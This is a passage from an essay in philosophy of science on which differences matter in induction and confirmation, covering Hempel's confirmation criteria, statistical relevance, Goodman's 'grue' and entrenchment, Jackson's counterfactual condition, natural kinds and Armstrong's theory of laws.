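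Suppose the experimenter tries to do better by mentioning the difference, and adds to her report that both balls are metal. By the satisfaction criterion, the report now also confirms that every body in the chamber is metal, including the elephant. (Hempel accepted results of this kind. He said that a single black object, if it were somebody's only evidence, would support the hypothesis that all objects are black.) She then adds that the elephant is not metal. Because the report now mentions the elephant, the development of H includes L(e, i), which she has not observed, and the report no longer confirms H. The same would happen if she had written only that the elephant is grey, so a difference that matters has the same effect as one that does not.

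She could also reword the law as the conditional that every body accelerates at g if it falls in a vacuum. If she then reports that the elephant has never fallen in a vacuum, the elephant becomes a confirming case, like the white elephant and the ravens.

Hempel wanted to define when evidence supports a hypothesis at all. He left the degree of support for later and did not try to settle how far the balls resemble the elephant. But he was committed to the step from the law to the elephant, because one of his conditions of adequacy, the consequence condition, requires that evidence confirming a hypothesis also confirm everything that follows from it.

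Hempel rejected the converse rule, that evidence for a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. If both rules held, the report "a is a raven" would confirm "a is a raven and Hooke's law holds", and would therefore confirm Hooke's law, which is about springs. Yet Hempel admitted that scientists count evidence for Galileo's law of falling bodies as evidence for Newton's law of gravitation, which is stronger. He explained that Galileo's law is Newton's law applied to the earth and a body near its surface, whereas "a is a raven" has no such connection with Hooke's law.

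The consequence condition fails if "confirms" means "makes more probable". Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that all metals fall alike and, independently, 0.5 to the claim that elephants fall as iron does. For her, the probability that both are true is 0.25. Tests on many metals then convince her of the first claim. The probability of the conjunction doubles to 0.5, so the tests have confirmed it, but only by confirming the claim about metals. The probability that elephants fall as iron does is still 0.5, even though that claim follows from the conjunction.

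Earman and Salmon give a more surprising case. Ten players, five of them women, enter a chess tournament with equal chances of winning. Five players are from out of town and five are seniors. Three of the women are both, the other two women are neither, and no man is both. Learning that a woman won raises the probability that an out-of-towner won and the probability that a senior won, each from 5/10 to 3/5. But it lowers the probability that the winner was at least one of the two from 7/10 to 3/5, even though this follows from each hypothesis. Evidence for a law can therefore support its prediction about the elephant only if there is already some reason to think that how metals fall bears on how elephants fall.

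Under Hempel's criterion, a report in observational terms also usually cannot confirm a hypothesis about unobservable things, such as the claim that every proton contains three quarks. The philosopher Clark Glymour addressed this by allowing investigators to use other hypotheses when they work out an instance of the one under test. Earman and Salmon illustrate his method with equal volumes of four gases. The carbon dioxide weighs 44 units and the carbon monoxide 28, so the extra oxygen accounts for 16. Subtracting 16 from the nitrous oxide's 44 leaves 28 for its nitrogen, which matches the weight of the pure nitrogen sample. The weights of three gases become relevant to a claim about a fourth because the chemist assumes something about what each gas contains. Hempel's definition, by contrast, does not depend on what the predicates mean, so it allows artificial predicates such as Nelson Goodman's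 "grue".

### Which variations make a series of tests stronger?

A hundred drops with the same two balls and a hundred drops with a hundred different materials both satisfy Hempel's 1945 definition, but scientists prefer the second series. Earman and Salmon, for example, say that solid support for Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, requires tests at other pressures and temperatures and on other gases.

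Hempel discussed this preference in his textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). One of his examples is Snell's law, a fixed rule for how light bends when it passes from one transparent medium into another. A hundred tests with air and water at a single angle support the law less than a hundred tests at different angles, and these support it less than tests that also vary the media.

Hempel held that background assumptions determine which variations are worth testing. Varied tests give a law more opportunities to fail, but so do endless variations that seem irrelevant. Snell's law, for example, implies that light will bend in the same way at full moon and at new moon, and whatever the colour of the experimenter's eyes. Physicists already accept that the phase of the moon does not affect refraction, so they gain little by varying it. Someone who knew almost nothing about light would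 have reason to vary it.

Hempel's historical example was a barometer experiment. In 1648 Florin Périer, Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law, carried a barometer up the Puy de Dôme in central France and found that the mercury stood more than three inches lower at the top than at the bottom. He repeated the measurement at several places on the summit, under cover and in the open, in wind, in fine weather and in mist. A modern physicist would skip most of these repeat measurements, but Périer had little idea what besides altitude might affect the mercury.

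Whether the moon's pull matters also depends on the property under test. It changes the acceleration of a falling body on earth by up to about one part in ten million, so people who measure g very precisely have to correct for it. Someone testing whether iron and brass balls fall alike can ignore it, because it affects both equally.

On Hempel's account, two investigators with different background knowledge can look at the same hundred tests and reasonably disagree about how varied they are. Background assumptions can also be wrong. Until the 1950s, physicists generally assumed that the laws of nature make no distinction between left and right. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this for the weak interaction, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues soon found that cobalt nuclei emit electrons mostly in the direction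 opposite to their spin, which could not happen if left and right were equivalent. Physicists had done many experiments on radioactive decay by then, but hardly any had varied the relevant factor.

### The requirement of maximal specificity

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel tried to say what makes a statistical explanation acceptable, and ran into the problem of whether a difference matters to an individual case. He imagined a patient, John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcal infection after treatment with penicillin. Jones's doctor explains the recovery by saying that most patients with such infections recover when they take penicillin. But some strains of the bacterium resist the drug.

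Hempel gave no figures, so the following ones are invented. They describe 1,000 patients who took penicillin for streptococcal infections.

| Patients | Number | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 936 | 93.6% |
| With a resistant strain | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| With another strain | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Admitted on a Monday | 125 | 117 | 93.6% |

Suppose Jones has a resistant strain. We can argue from the first row that he will very probably recover, since 93.6% of treated patients do. But we can also argue from the second row that he very probably will not, since 90% of patients like him do not. Both arguments have true premises but reach conflicting conclusions, which could never happen if both were deductively valid.

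The strain makes a difference because it changes the probability of recovery. More generally, within a class A, a property C is statistically relevant to B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A),

that is, if the proportion of Bs among the As that are C differs from the proportion among As in general. Here the two figures are 10% and 93.6%, so the resistant strain is relevant to recovery. Being admitted on a Monday leaves the figure at 93.6%, so it is irrelevant. This comes close to the definition needed for the elephant, because it does not require anyone to know the law in advance. It also makes relevance depend on the property in question. The strain may have no bearing at all on whether a patient is left-handed.

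Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity says how an explanation must deal with such facts. Suppose an explanation accounts for b's being G by saying that b is an F and that the probability of G among Fs is r. If the explanation's premises, together with everything scientists accept at the time, imply that b also belongs to a narrower class within F, they must also imply that the probability of G in that class is r. Hempel made one exception, for probabilities that are true by mathematics alone. Without this exception, somebody could always place Jones in the class of treated patients who recovered, where the recovery rate is trivially 100%.

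The two arguments about Jones cannot both meet this requirement. If they did, 93.6% of patients in both classes would recover and 90% would not, which adds up to more than 100%. Since the doctor knows about the resistant strain, she has to use the second row.

Hempel also described a case in which most differences do not matter. Half of any quantity of the radioactive gas radon decays in 3.82 days, so a sample of 10 milligrams shrinks to about 2.5 milligrams in 7.64 days. A physicist explaining this result can ignore the sample's temperature and pressure, because according to accepted theory the rate of decay depends only on the structure of the atoms. Other facts about the sample can still be relevant. If somebody measured it an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams, far more than expected, a final amount close to 2.5 milligrams would become very improbable, and the explanation would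 have to take the measurement into account.

The radon example also shows how demanding the requirement is. Every individual belongs to countless narrower classes. Jones belongs to the class of people who live on his street and the class of people born on the same day of the week as him, and strictly speaking the doctor's information must include a recovery rate for each such class. The physicist can meet the requirement because her theory rules out everything except atomic structure as irrelevant. The doctor has no comparable theory of recovery. Someone who has dropped a thousand metal balls in a vacuum and knows nothing else about falling is in an even worse position. Her argument about the elephant fails the requirement because she has no figure for living bodies, which seems right. But her argument about iron balls painted red also fails, because she has no figure for those either.

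Wesley Salmon, in *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971), made statistical relevance the basis of explanation. He called a class homogeneous with respect to a property if no factor divides it into parts in which the property has different probabilities. He excluded factors that nobody could identify without already knowing who has the property, such as having recovered. The treated patients as a whole are not homogeneous with respect to recovery, because their probability of recovery depends on the strain. If no other factor divides the patients with a resistant strain, they are the right class for Jones.

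Hempel referred to the narrowest class to which a case is known to belong, whereas Salmon wanted the broadest homogeneous class. A class that is narrower than necessary brings in irrelevant facts. In Salmon's example, a man takes his wife's contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. Men don't become pregnant whether or not they take the pills, so the pills don't explain why he didn't.

Alberto Coffa raised a more basic objection in *Hempel's Ambiguity* (1974). Hempel held that a statistical explanation is acceptable only relative to what scientists know at a given time. He conceded that, unlike a deductive explanation, it can't be true independently of what anyone knows. Coffa asked what people could then believe when they believe they have found such an explanation. He argued that calling an event explained relative to a body of knowledge should mean that, as far as anyone can tell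 from that knowledge, the event really is explained. But Hempel's account gave "really explained" no meaning for statistical explanations.

Coffa's objection also applies to relevant differences. A European naturalist in 1600 knew nothing that made a swan's continent relevant to its colour. If relevance is relative to what people know, the continent became relevant only when travellers reported black swans. It is more natural to say that the continent had always been relevant and nobody in Europe knew. Salmon's definition allows this, because the class of all swans was never homogeneous with respect to colour. But the naturalist could not have used that definition to find her mistake, because she would have needed the proportion of white swans in Australia, and no European had yet seen a swan there.

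## Why do we project "green" and not "grue"?

An electrician who finds that one piece of copper conducts electricity has some reason to expect that the next piece will too. But learning that one man in a room is his parents' third son is no reason to think that the man beside him is also a third son. The philosopher Nelson Goodman drew this contrast in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). "All copper conducts electricity" and "all men now in this room are third sons" have the same logical form, and each has one positive instance. Hempel's satisfaction criterion depends only on form, so it treats the two instances alike.

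Goodman called a generalisation lawlike if its instances can support it, whether or not it is true. The generalisation about third sons is not lawlike. It may happen to be true, but we could establish it only by asking every man in the room. The same is true of the generalisation about the bus passengers' prime-numbered birthdays, which we could establish only by asking every passenger.

Goodman argued that we can't identify accidental generalisations by their mention of a particular place or time, such as this room now. "All grass is green" is logically equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green", which mentions London. Under Hempel's equivalence condition, equivalent sentences have the same support, so we can't disqualify the second sentence and keep the first. We could also invent a single word for the men now in this room, and the generalisation that they are all third sons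 would then mention no place.

### Green, grue and the next emerald

Goodman's best-known argument uses an invented predicate, *grue*, which is defined in terms of a time t, say the end of 2030. A thing is grue if and only if either someone examines it before t and it is green, or nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A thing does not have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that nobody examines until 2031 is grue if it has been blue all along.

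Suppose that before t jewellers examined 1,000 emeralds and found every one green. Every one is also grue, because it is green and was examined before t. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore each have 1,000 positive instances and no exceptions. Then a miner digs up a new emerald in 2031. If all emeralds are green, this one is green, but if all emeralds are grue, it is blue, because a stone that was not examined before t is grue only if it is blue.

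The 1,000 stones confirm both hypotheses under Hempel's definition. By his consequence condition, they also confirm whatever follows from either hypothesis, including the claim that every emerald not examined before t is blue. Goodman could have used any other property instead of "blue", so the same green stones would confirm that later emeralds are red or soft. If observations support every prediction equally, they don't help us choose one.

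Examining more emeralds before t does not help either. Both hypotheses imply that these emeralds will look green, so the results cannot change the ratio of the hypotheses' probabilities. If a jeweller starts out thinking the green hypothesis is a thousand times more probable than the grue one, she will still think it is exactly that much more probable after examining a million stones, so her preference for green must come from something other than the stones.

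The argument can be made without dates or colours, using any feature that every tested case has and the target cases lack. Say that a body falls *splitwise* in a vacuum if it is metal and accelerates at g, or is not metal and accelerates at half of g. An experimenter has dropped iron, brass, lead and fifty other metals, and found that all of them fall splitwise. If all bodies accelerate at g, an elephant that falls 20 metres in a vacuum lands after √(2 × 20/9.81) = 2.0 seconds. If all bodies fall splitwise, it lands after √(2 × 20/4.905) = 2.9 seconds. The experimenter cannot find out which is true by testing metals, however many she tests.

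An odd, two-part definition is not enough to disqualify a predicate from being projected. In 1600, "native to Australia and black, or native elsewhere and white" fitted every swan Europeans had seen, and it is much nearer the truth about swans than "white" is. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) quotes the philosopher John Moreland, who made a similar point in 1976 when he wrote that people might reasonably project either sort of hypothesis in suitable circumstances.

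Scientists meet the same difficulty whenever they draw a curve through a set of measurements. Earman and Salmon illustrate it with a gas that fills 1 cubic foot at a pressure of 1 atmosphere and half a cubic foot at 2. Boyle's law, V = 1/P, fits both measurements, but so does the straight line V = 1.5 − 0.5P. At 3 atmospheres Boyle's law gives a third of a cubic foot and the line gives zero, so a third measurement eliminates the line. It does not eliminate

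V = 1/P + 0.05(P − 1)(P − 2)(P − 3),

which agrees with Boyle's law at 1, 2 and 3 atmospheres but at 4 gives 0.55 cubic feet instead of 0.25. Infinitely many other curves also pass through any finite set of points. The usual advice is to choose the simplest, but, as Earman and Salmon point out, testing a hypothesis by its predictions does not explain why simplicity should matter.

### Why the date in the definition does not help

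Most people's first reaction to "grue" is that its definition contains a date and the definition of "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap similarly suggested in 1947 that people may project purely qualitative predicates, which describe a thing without referring to any particular object, place or time.

Goodman answered by inventing a second predicate, *bleen*. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. The four words are then related as follows.

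| Colour | If someone examines it before t | If nobody examines it before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

The first row gives a definition of "green" that mentions the date t. A thing is green if and only if either someone examines it before t and it is grue, or nobody examines it before t and it is bleen. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen things could complain that our word "green" is artificial, since it lumps together grue things examined before t and bleen things not examined before t. Which words look simple depends on the words a speaker starts with. So does which hypothesis looks simplest, if simplicity is measured by the length of the definitions.

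According to Warren, philosophers have doubted whether anyone could grow up speaking that way, but nobody disputes that the definitions are correct. Richard Swinburne looked for a difference in how people apply the words. A jeweller can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell whether it is grue, she also has to know whether anyone examined it before t. Swinburne concluded that when the two sorts of predicate give conflicting predictions, people should project the sort they can apply without such information.

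This seems to be a real difference between "green" and "grue", and redefining the words does not remove it. But it's hard to see why the way a jeweller recognises a colour should affect the colour of stones still underground. Swinburne's test also doesn't help with falling bodies. To find out whether a ball falls splitwise, the experimenter needs to know its acceleration and whether it is metal, and she can learn both without a calendar or a map.

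### Entrenchment

Goodman looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in the history of the words. People have used "green" to make predictions about leaves, stones and much else, but nobody has used "grue" that way. He called a predicate well entrenched if people have often projected it like this, and he built a theory of induction on the idea.

The first step in the theory is to rule out hypotheses on the evidence alone. At a given time, a hypothesis is supported if people have found at least one positive instance, violated if they have found a counterexample, and exhausted if no cases remain to examine. A hypothesis is a candidate for projection only if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted. Up to t, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet these conditions.

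The next step is to look for candidates that conflict, meaning that they cannot both be right about some unexamined case. The "green" and "grue" hypotheses conflict only because some emeralds remain unexamined. If jewellers had examined every emerald before t, both hypotheses would be true and we would have no reason to prefer either.

When two hypotheses conflict, the better entrenched one overrides the other, unless it also conflicts with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still. "All emeralds are green" therefore overrides "all emeralds are grue". The exception prevents an overridden hypothesis from overriding others. Suppose C is better entrenched than B, and B is better entrenched than A. If B conflicts with both A and C, then C overrides B, and B can't override A.

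Goodman called a hypothesis projectible if every candidate that conflicts with it is overridden, unprojectible if it is overridden itself, and nonprojectible if neither happens. Suppose that every swan people have examined is white and every bird they have examined on a certain remote lake is black, and then someone hears a swan on the lake. "All swans are white" and "all birds on the lake are black" conflict about this bird, and neither is clearly better entrenched, so both are nonprojectible. The evidence so far gives no reason to prefer either, so someone has to see what color the bird is.

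The rule about overriding comes from the third edition of the book, in 1973, which follows a simpler version of the theory that Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler published in 1970. This single rule compares whole hypotheses, taking into account both their subjects and their predicates. The first edition had several rules, which compared predicates in different positions in a hypothesis. Goodman needed more than one because the trick also works on the subject of a sentence. An *emeruby* is an emerald examined before t or a ruby not examined before t. All the emerubies examined so far have been green, and if all emerubies are green, the next new ruby will be green too. "Green" is as well entrenched as any colour word, so the problem must be "emeruby", which is much less entrenched than "ruby".

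The most common complaint about the theory is that it rewards habit. If people had made their predictions with "grue", the theory would tell them to expect blue emeralds. Goodman accepted that his answer was close to that of Hume, who had also traced induction to habit, but he did not consider this a weakness. He compared induction with deduction, where logicians justify a rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences people accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When the two disagree, they adjust one or the other. Goodman thought that rules of induction could be justified only in this way, and that Hume had already shown that a guarantee of future success was impossible.

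This is a fair reply to someone who wants a proof that induction will work. It is less satisfying as an answer to Mill, who wanted to know why some inductions are better than others. Entrenchment explains why people expect green emeralds, but gives no reason why an emerald in the ground should fit the words that people have used most often. (W. V. Quine sought a reason in natural kinds, and in the evolution of our sense of similarity.)

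Critics have also worried that the theory would hold back science, since a new term has no record of past projections. Goodman shared the worry and wanted room for terms such as "radioactive", which had once been new. He answered that a new term can have a long record if it picks out the same things as an old one, because the class of things becomes entrenched, not the word. A chemist who invents another name for copper can project it at once. New terms can also inherit entrenchment from broader ones through what Goodman called overhypotheses, which are generalisations about kinds, such as that each metal has one melting point. And poor entrenchment rules out a hypothesis only if the hypothesis conflicts with a better entrenched one. When chemists first guessed from a few samples that all radium is radioactive, no established generalisation about radium implied the opposite.

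These answers seem good enough for most new terms. The theory does worse when the tested cases differ from the target cases in a way that matters. It gives the right result for the metal balls, since people have often projected constant accelerations and nobody has projected "splitwise". But suppose the experimenter has dropped only small balls, from 2 metres, in air. "All balls fall alike in air" is supported, unviolated and unexhausted. So is the rival claim that balls under 10 cm across fall alike and larger ones fall faster. The first hypothesis uses more familiar predicates, so it would override the second, although the second is closer to the truth.

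Similarly, "all swans are white" met every condition for being projectible in 1600, although it was false. This doesn't refute Goodman, who never claimed that projectible hypotheses are always true. But Mill distrusted the inference because colour varies so much among animals, and the record of past uses of "white" could not have supplied that reason.

### Jackson's counterfactual condition

In *Grue* (1975), the philosopher Frank Jackson argued that every consistent predicate is projectible, and that a bad induction goes wrong in the step from particular tested cases to particular target cases. In one of his examples, someone has seen lobsters only on dinner plates, where they were all red, and knows they would not have been red if they hadn't been boiled. These lobsters give her no evidence that lobsters in the sea are red, but they are good evidence that the next boiled lobster will be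 red, so there is nothing wrong with the predicate "red".

Jackson stated this as a general condition. Suppose all the tested Fs are both H and G. They do not support the claim that Fs that are not H are also G if the investigator knows that the tested Fs would not have been G had they not been H. In the lobster example, F is being a lobster, H is being boiled and G is being red. A claim about what would have happened if things had been different, such as the claim that the tested lobsters would not have been red had they not been boiled, is called a counterfactual.

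| Tested cases | What they share (H) | Property to project (G) | Would they have been G without H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobsters on plates | boiled | red | no |
| Emeralds | examined before t | green | yes |
| Emeralds | examined before t | grue | no |
| Metal balls in a vacuum | made of metal | accelerates at g | yes |
| Metal balls in a vacuum | made of metal | falls splitwise | no |

The third row shows Jackson's solution to Goodman's puzzle. If nobody had examined one of the green emeralds that jewellers examined before t, it would still have been green, because looking at a stone does not change its colour. But it would not have been grue, because a green stone that nobody examines before t is not grue. The emerald is grue only because someone examined it before t, just as the lobster is red only because someone boiled it, so it does not support the claim that unexamined emeralds are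 grue.

This has two advantages over entrenchment. It does not depend on which words people have used, and it explains what is wrong with projecting "grue" by pointing to a mistake people also make with ordinary words. Arruda (2022), in *Uma alternativa contrafactual ao paradoxo ‘grue’*, reports that Jackson also objected to Goodman's definition itself, which he thought combined properties that do not belong together.

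The metal balls are a harder case for Jackson's condition. The answers in the last two rows are correct, but physicists know them because they already know that material makes no difference to a fall in a vacuum, which is what the experimenter with an iron ball and a brass ball is trying to find out. If she doesn't know how a body of some other material would have fallen in place of the brass ball, the condition blocks neither projection, and she still has two conflicting predictions about the elephant. The condition works well for "grue" because everyone already agrees that examining an emerald doesn't affect its colour.

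It can also be unclear what the counterfactual means. We know what it would be for a lobster to escape the pot, but it is much less clear what it would be for this brass ball to have been an elephant. It is probably better to ask what an elephant would have done if someone had dropped it instead of the ball.

Another difficulty is that Jackson's condition does not block the failed inference from European swans to Australian ones. To apply the condition, we have to ask whether a white English swan would have been white if it had lived in Australia. It would have been. Settlers took white swans to Northam in Western Australia, and their descendants there are still white. The continent was statistically relevant to colour, in Salmon's sense, because a different species lived there, but no individual swan's colour depended on it.

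Jackson's condition also doesn't separate the copper inference from the third-son inference. A man in the room who is a third son would still have been one if nobody had asked him, so the condition allows us to infer that the man beside him is a third son too. The condition rules out one kind of bad induction, but it doesn't explain why the evidence in a good induction supports the conclusion.

### Bad samples, and whether the answer assumes too much

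Jackson required the investigator to know the counterfactual, which Warren considers extremely demanding. In 1980, Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the account to require only justified belief. Samir Okasha, who argued that different inductions rest on different presuppositions, also requires only belief. Godfrey-Smith (2003), in *Goodman’s Problem and Scientific Methodology*, dropped the requirement about the investigator's state of mind and instead required the counterfactual to be true.

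He also connected the puzzle with the ordinary problem of collecting data without distorting it. For example, some patients' blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it. If a researcher measures a thousand of these patients in a clinic and concludes that their blood pressure is just as high at home, she makes the same kind of mistake as someone who projects "grue". The patients would not have had those readings if nobody had been measuring them in a clinic. A larger sample would not correct the error, but a monitor worn at home might.

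On this view, "grue" is an extreme case of a problem that statisticians already guard against, in which the way people examine things affects whether those things have the property. But a sample can also mislead because of how it was selected. A biologist whose net has a 5 cm mesh catches no small fish. The fish she catches would have been just as long if she had left them in the sea, but she would be wrong to conclude that the sea contains only large fish.

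Godfrey-Smith's version also allows a difference to be relevant before anyone knows about it. If examining emeralds turned them green, it would be a mistake to project "green" from examined emeralds to unexamined ones, even for people who had every reason to think that looking didn't affect the colour. Warren distinguishes two kinds of inductive warrant. One depends on the investigator's own beliefs and reasons, and the other can depend on facts she has no access to. Okasha's version is about the first kind and Godfrey-Smith's about the second. Suppose a jeweller wrongly believes that her green emeralds would have been blue if nobody had looked at them. She would be warranted in projecting "grue" according to Okasha, but not according to Godfrey-Smith.

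The main objection to all these accounts, which Adina Roskies raised against Jackson in 2008, is that a defender of "grue" can use the same kind of argument. We say that an examined emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but the defender says that it would still have been grue, and therefore blue. He can then use his counterfactual to justify projecting "grue", as we use ours to justify projecting "green". Roskies argued that we cannot claim to know that our counterfactual is the correct one without assuming what is in dispute.

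Warren replies that this is not like Goodman's exchange of definitions. Both sides can accept that "green" is definable from "grue" and "bleen", because a definition is not a claim about emeralds, whereas the counterfactuals are. Someone who thinks that emeralds would have been blue if nobody had examined them must think that a stone's colour depends on whether people look at it, which conflicts with much of physics and chemistry. Scientists accept those theories because they explain many different observations, so Warren does not think it is circular to use them to judge a newly invented predicate. He concedes that a full account of how we know such things would be long, and mentions Jackson's remark that defending his approach properly would take a very long book.

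Christopher Dorst (2016) gave a version of the objection that rests on judgments of similarity and does not require the defender of "grue" to disagree about physics. Philosophers commonly hold that a counterfactual is true if, in the situations most similar to the actual one where its first part is true, its second part is true as well. Dorst suggested that someone who thinks in terms of "grue" would find grue things similar to one another. For him, a situation in which the unexamined emerald is blue would be closer to reality than one in which it is green. Warren answers that a person who used "similar" so differently would no longer mean what we mean by it, or by "would have been", so he and we would be speaking different languages and would not disagree.

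Warren's answer to Dorst may be right about language, but it does little to help someone predict the colour of the next emerald. If two people expect different colours, they disagree about the emerald, whatever they mean by "similar". His answer to Roskies is stronger, because it gives a reason to expect green.

Goodman had a deeper reason to distrust answers of this kind. In the first chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he argues that counterfactuals depend on laws. We accept that a dry match would have lit if someone had struck it because we accept general laws about matches. Accidental generalisations do not support counterfactuals in this way. Even if every coin in Goodman's pocket on a certain day was silver, it does not follow that a penny would have been silver if he had put it there. To decide which counterfactuals to accept, we therefore need to know which generalisations are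 lawlike, and for Goodman those are the ones that their instances can support. So using counterfactuals to explain which generalisations those are seems circular.

Warren breaks the circle by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning, as Moreland had done. People accept the broad theories behind their counterfactuals because those theories explain a wide range of facts, and then use them to judge inductions from tested cases. This seems right for emeralds. Nobody learned by counting emeralds that looking at a stone doesn't change its colour, and the physics of light would still hold if there were no emeralds. The experimenter in the vacuum chamber cannot use a theory of falling in this way, because her tests are meant to help her arrive at one. She could drop a wooden ball to find out how one would have fallen, but she would then have to ask whether what is true of wood is also true of elephants.

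## Do natural kinds, laws or local facts decide which differences matter?

Goodman explained the preference for "green" by the history of the word. Other philosophers have looked for the explanation in the emeralds themselves. On their view, an electrician may generalise from one piece of copper because of something about copper, even if nobody has ever made a prediction about it before. They disagree about what that is. Some say that copper is a natural kind, others that a law connects being copper with conducting electricity, and others that physicists and chemists have discovered particular facts about metals.

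### Why one member of a kind can stand in for another

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, treated Hempel's ravens and Goodman's emeralds as a single puzzle about which predicates are projectible. He proposed that the projectible predicates are those that pick out kinds. He thought "raven" and "black" are projectible but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not. Non-ravens include swans, elephants and sheets of paper, which have nothing in common that would make one a guide to the next. On Quine's view, a white swan therefore does not support even the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens, so the paradox does not arise. "Grue" fails in a similar way, because it groups some green stones with some blue ones.

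He could not define a kind in more basic terms. Things belong to the same kind if they are similar enough in the right respects, and "similar" needs explaining as much as "kind" does. So he turned to biology. People and other animals are born with a sense of which things resemble each other, and without it a child could not learn even a first colour word. Animals whose sense of resemblance gave them false expectations tended to die before reproducing. Unlike entrenchment, this gives a reason why our ways of sorting things should fit the world fairly well.

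Natural selection gives us reason to trust the eye mainly about things that mattered to our ancestors, such as the colour of fruit, and Quine accepted that science has to correct it. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, yet zoologists class it with the kangaroo. Anyone's eye would group an iron ball with a brass ball and leave out an elephant, but that grouping doesn't help predict how they fall in a vacuum, because all three fall at the same rate. Quine expected scientists in a mature field to replace a general notion of similarity with specific ones taken from their theories, as chemists do when they compare molecules by their atoms.

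Later realists tried to explain why the properties of a kind occur together. Sankey (1997), in *Induction and Natural Kinds*, describes the answer that Hilary Kornblith took over from Richard Boyd. They regard a kind as a cluster of properties that sustain one another even when conditions around them change. A swan's webbed feet, long neck and diet of water plants all suit the same way of life, and swans inherit them together. Because only some combinations of properties are stable, a naturalist who has examined one swan can infer that another bird with the same neck and bill also has webbed feet.

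Sankey follows Brian Ellis, who makes the stronger claim that members of a natural kind share essential properties, which they could not lack and still belong to the kind. Ellis takes these properties to be ultimately causal powers. A particle that did not repel electrons, for example, would not be an electron. On this view, unobserved members of a kind have the same essential properties as observed ones, and Sankey thinks this answers Hume's problem of induction. An obvious objection is that the argument is circular. Philosophers believe in such kinds because they seem to best explain the success of science, and inference to the best explanation is itself a form of induction. Sankey replies that he is trying to justify enumerative induction, which is a different form of inference, but he leaves open whether his defence is circular in some deeper way.

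Even if he is right about Hume, someone who knows that two things belong to one kind does not thereby know which properties to project from one to the other. Members of a species share their general anatomy but differ in size, age and sometimes colour. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher of science John Norton gives the example of a chemist who finds a perfectly cubic crystal of common salt. The chemist would conclude that every salt crystal belongs to the cubic system, a class of shapes with three equal axes at right angles, but not that every salt crystal is a perfect cube. Salt can also form octahedra, which belong to the same system, for instance when urea is present. Both inferences are about the same kind, salt, and "perfect cube" seems as natural a description as "cubic system".

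Sankey conjectures that good inductions mostly project essential properties and bad ones accidental properties, though an accidental property may be safe to project if the essential ones determine it. This distinction probably sorts the examples correctly, but an investigator can use it only if she already knows which properties are essential. Boyd's version offers more guidance, because the investigator can ask whether the process that keeps a kind's properties clustered together also maintains the property she wants to project. Natural selection keeps swans' feet webbed, since a swan without webbed feet would swim badly, but it is much less clear that any similar process keeps swans white.

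Kinds are also little help when an inference crosses from one kind to another. Iron is an element, brass is a mixture of copper and zinc in no fixed proportion, and elephants are animals. The narrowest kind that contains all three may be the class of material bodies, whose members fall alike in a vacuum but not in air. Sankey considers a similar difficulty. Cars are not a natural kind, but we can soundly infer by induction that stepping in front of a moving car is dangerous. He answers that the danger comes from a large mass moving fast, and that a charging buffalo or a boulder rolling downhill is dangerous for much the same reason. That seems true, but then the relevant similarity between a car and a buffalo is their mass and speed, which two members of the same kind need not share.

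### Laws that connect properties

A law can apply to many kinds at once, as Newton's law of gravitation does, so laws may show which differences matter even where kinds do not. Whether they can depends on what a law is. If the law that all Fs are Gs is only the fact that every F, past and future, is a G, it is hard to see why tested Fs should bear on untested ones. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times. The probability that all ten tosses land heads is 1 in 1,024 before the first toss and 1 in 2 after nine heads. The nine heads make the generalisation 512 times more probable, but only because fewer tosses remain that could falsify it, and the tenth toss is no more likely to land heads than it was at the start.

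Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley in 1977, and David Armstrong in *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983), proposed that a law relates properties to each other and does not just summarise what happens to the things that have them. For Armstrong, a property such as being copper is a universal, which is literally the same in every piece of copper. A law is a relation of necessitation between two universals, which he wrote as N(F, G). If being F necessitates being G, then whatever is F must be G. Armstrong thought such relations were contingent, so copper could have failed to conduct electricity. The theory fits Goodman's contrast well, because being copper may necessitate conducting electricity, but standing in a certain room does not necessitate being a third son.

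Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, sets out Armstrong's argument that necessary connections between properties make induction rational. We first infer N(F, G), the law that being F necessitates being G, as the best explanation of why all observed Fs are Gs. We then deduce that the unobserved Fs are Gs too. Armstrong held that nobody who thinks of laws as mere regularities can take the first step. For them, the law is just the fact that the observed Fs are Gs together with the fact that the unobserved ones are, and neither fact explains why the observed Fs are Gs.

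Beebee grants, for the sake of argument, that necessary connections explain regularities, but she objects that only the observed regularity needs explaining. The hypothesis that a necessary connection between F and G has held so far explains that regularity as well as the hypothesis that the connection holds for all time does, and the weaker hypothesis implies nothing about the next F. We need induction to get from "so far" to "always", and induction is what Armstrong was trying to justify.

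Beebee argues that a necessary connection could be temporary. Armstrong made the relation between F and G contingent, so it could hold at one time and not at another. She imagines God gluing F and G together for a few billion years and then removing the glue. If someone objects that only permanent connections count as "necessity", she can define another relation that guarantees Gs only up to some date. Armstrong himself allowed for "cosmic epochs" with different laws.

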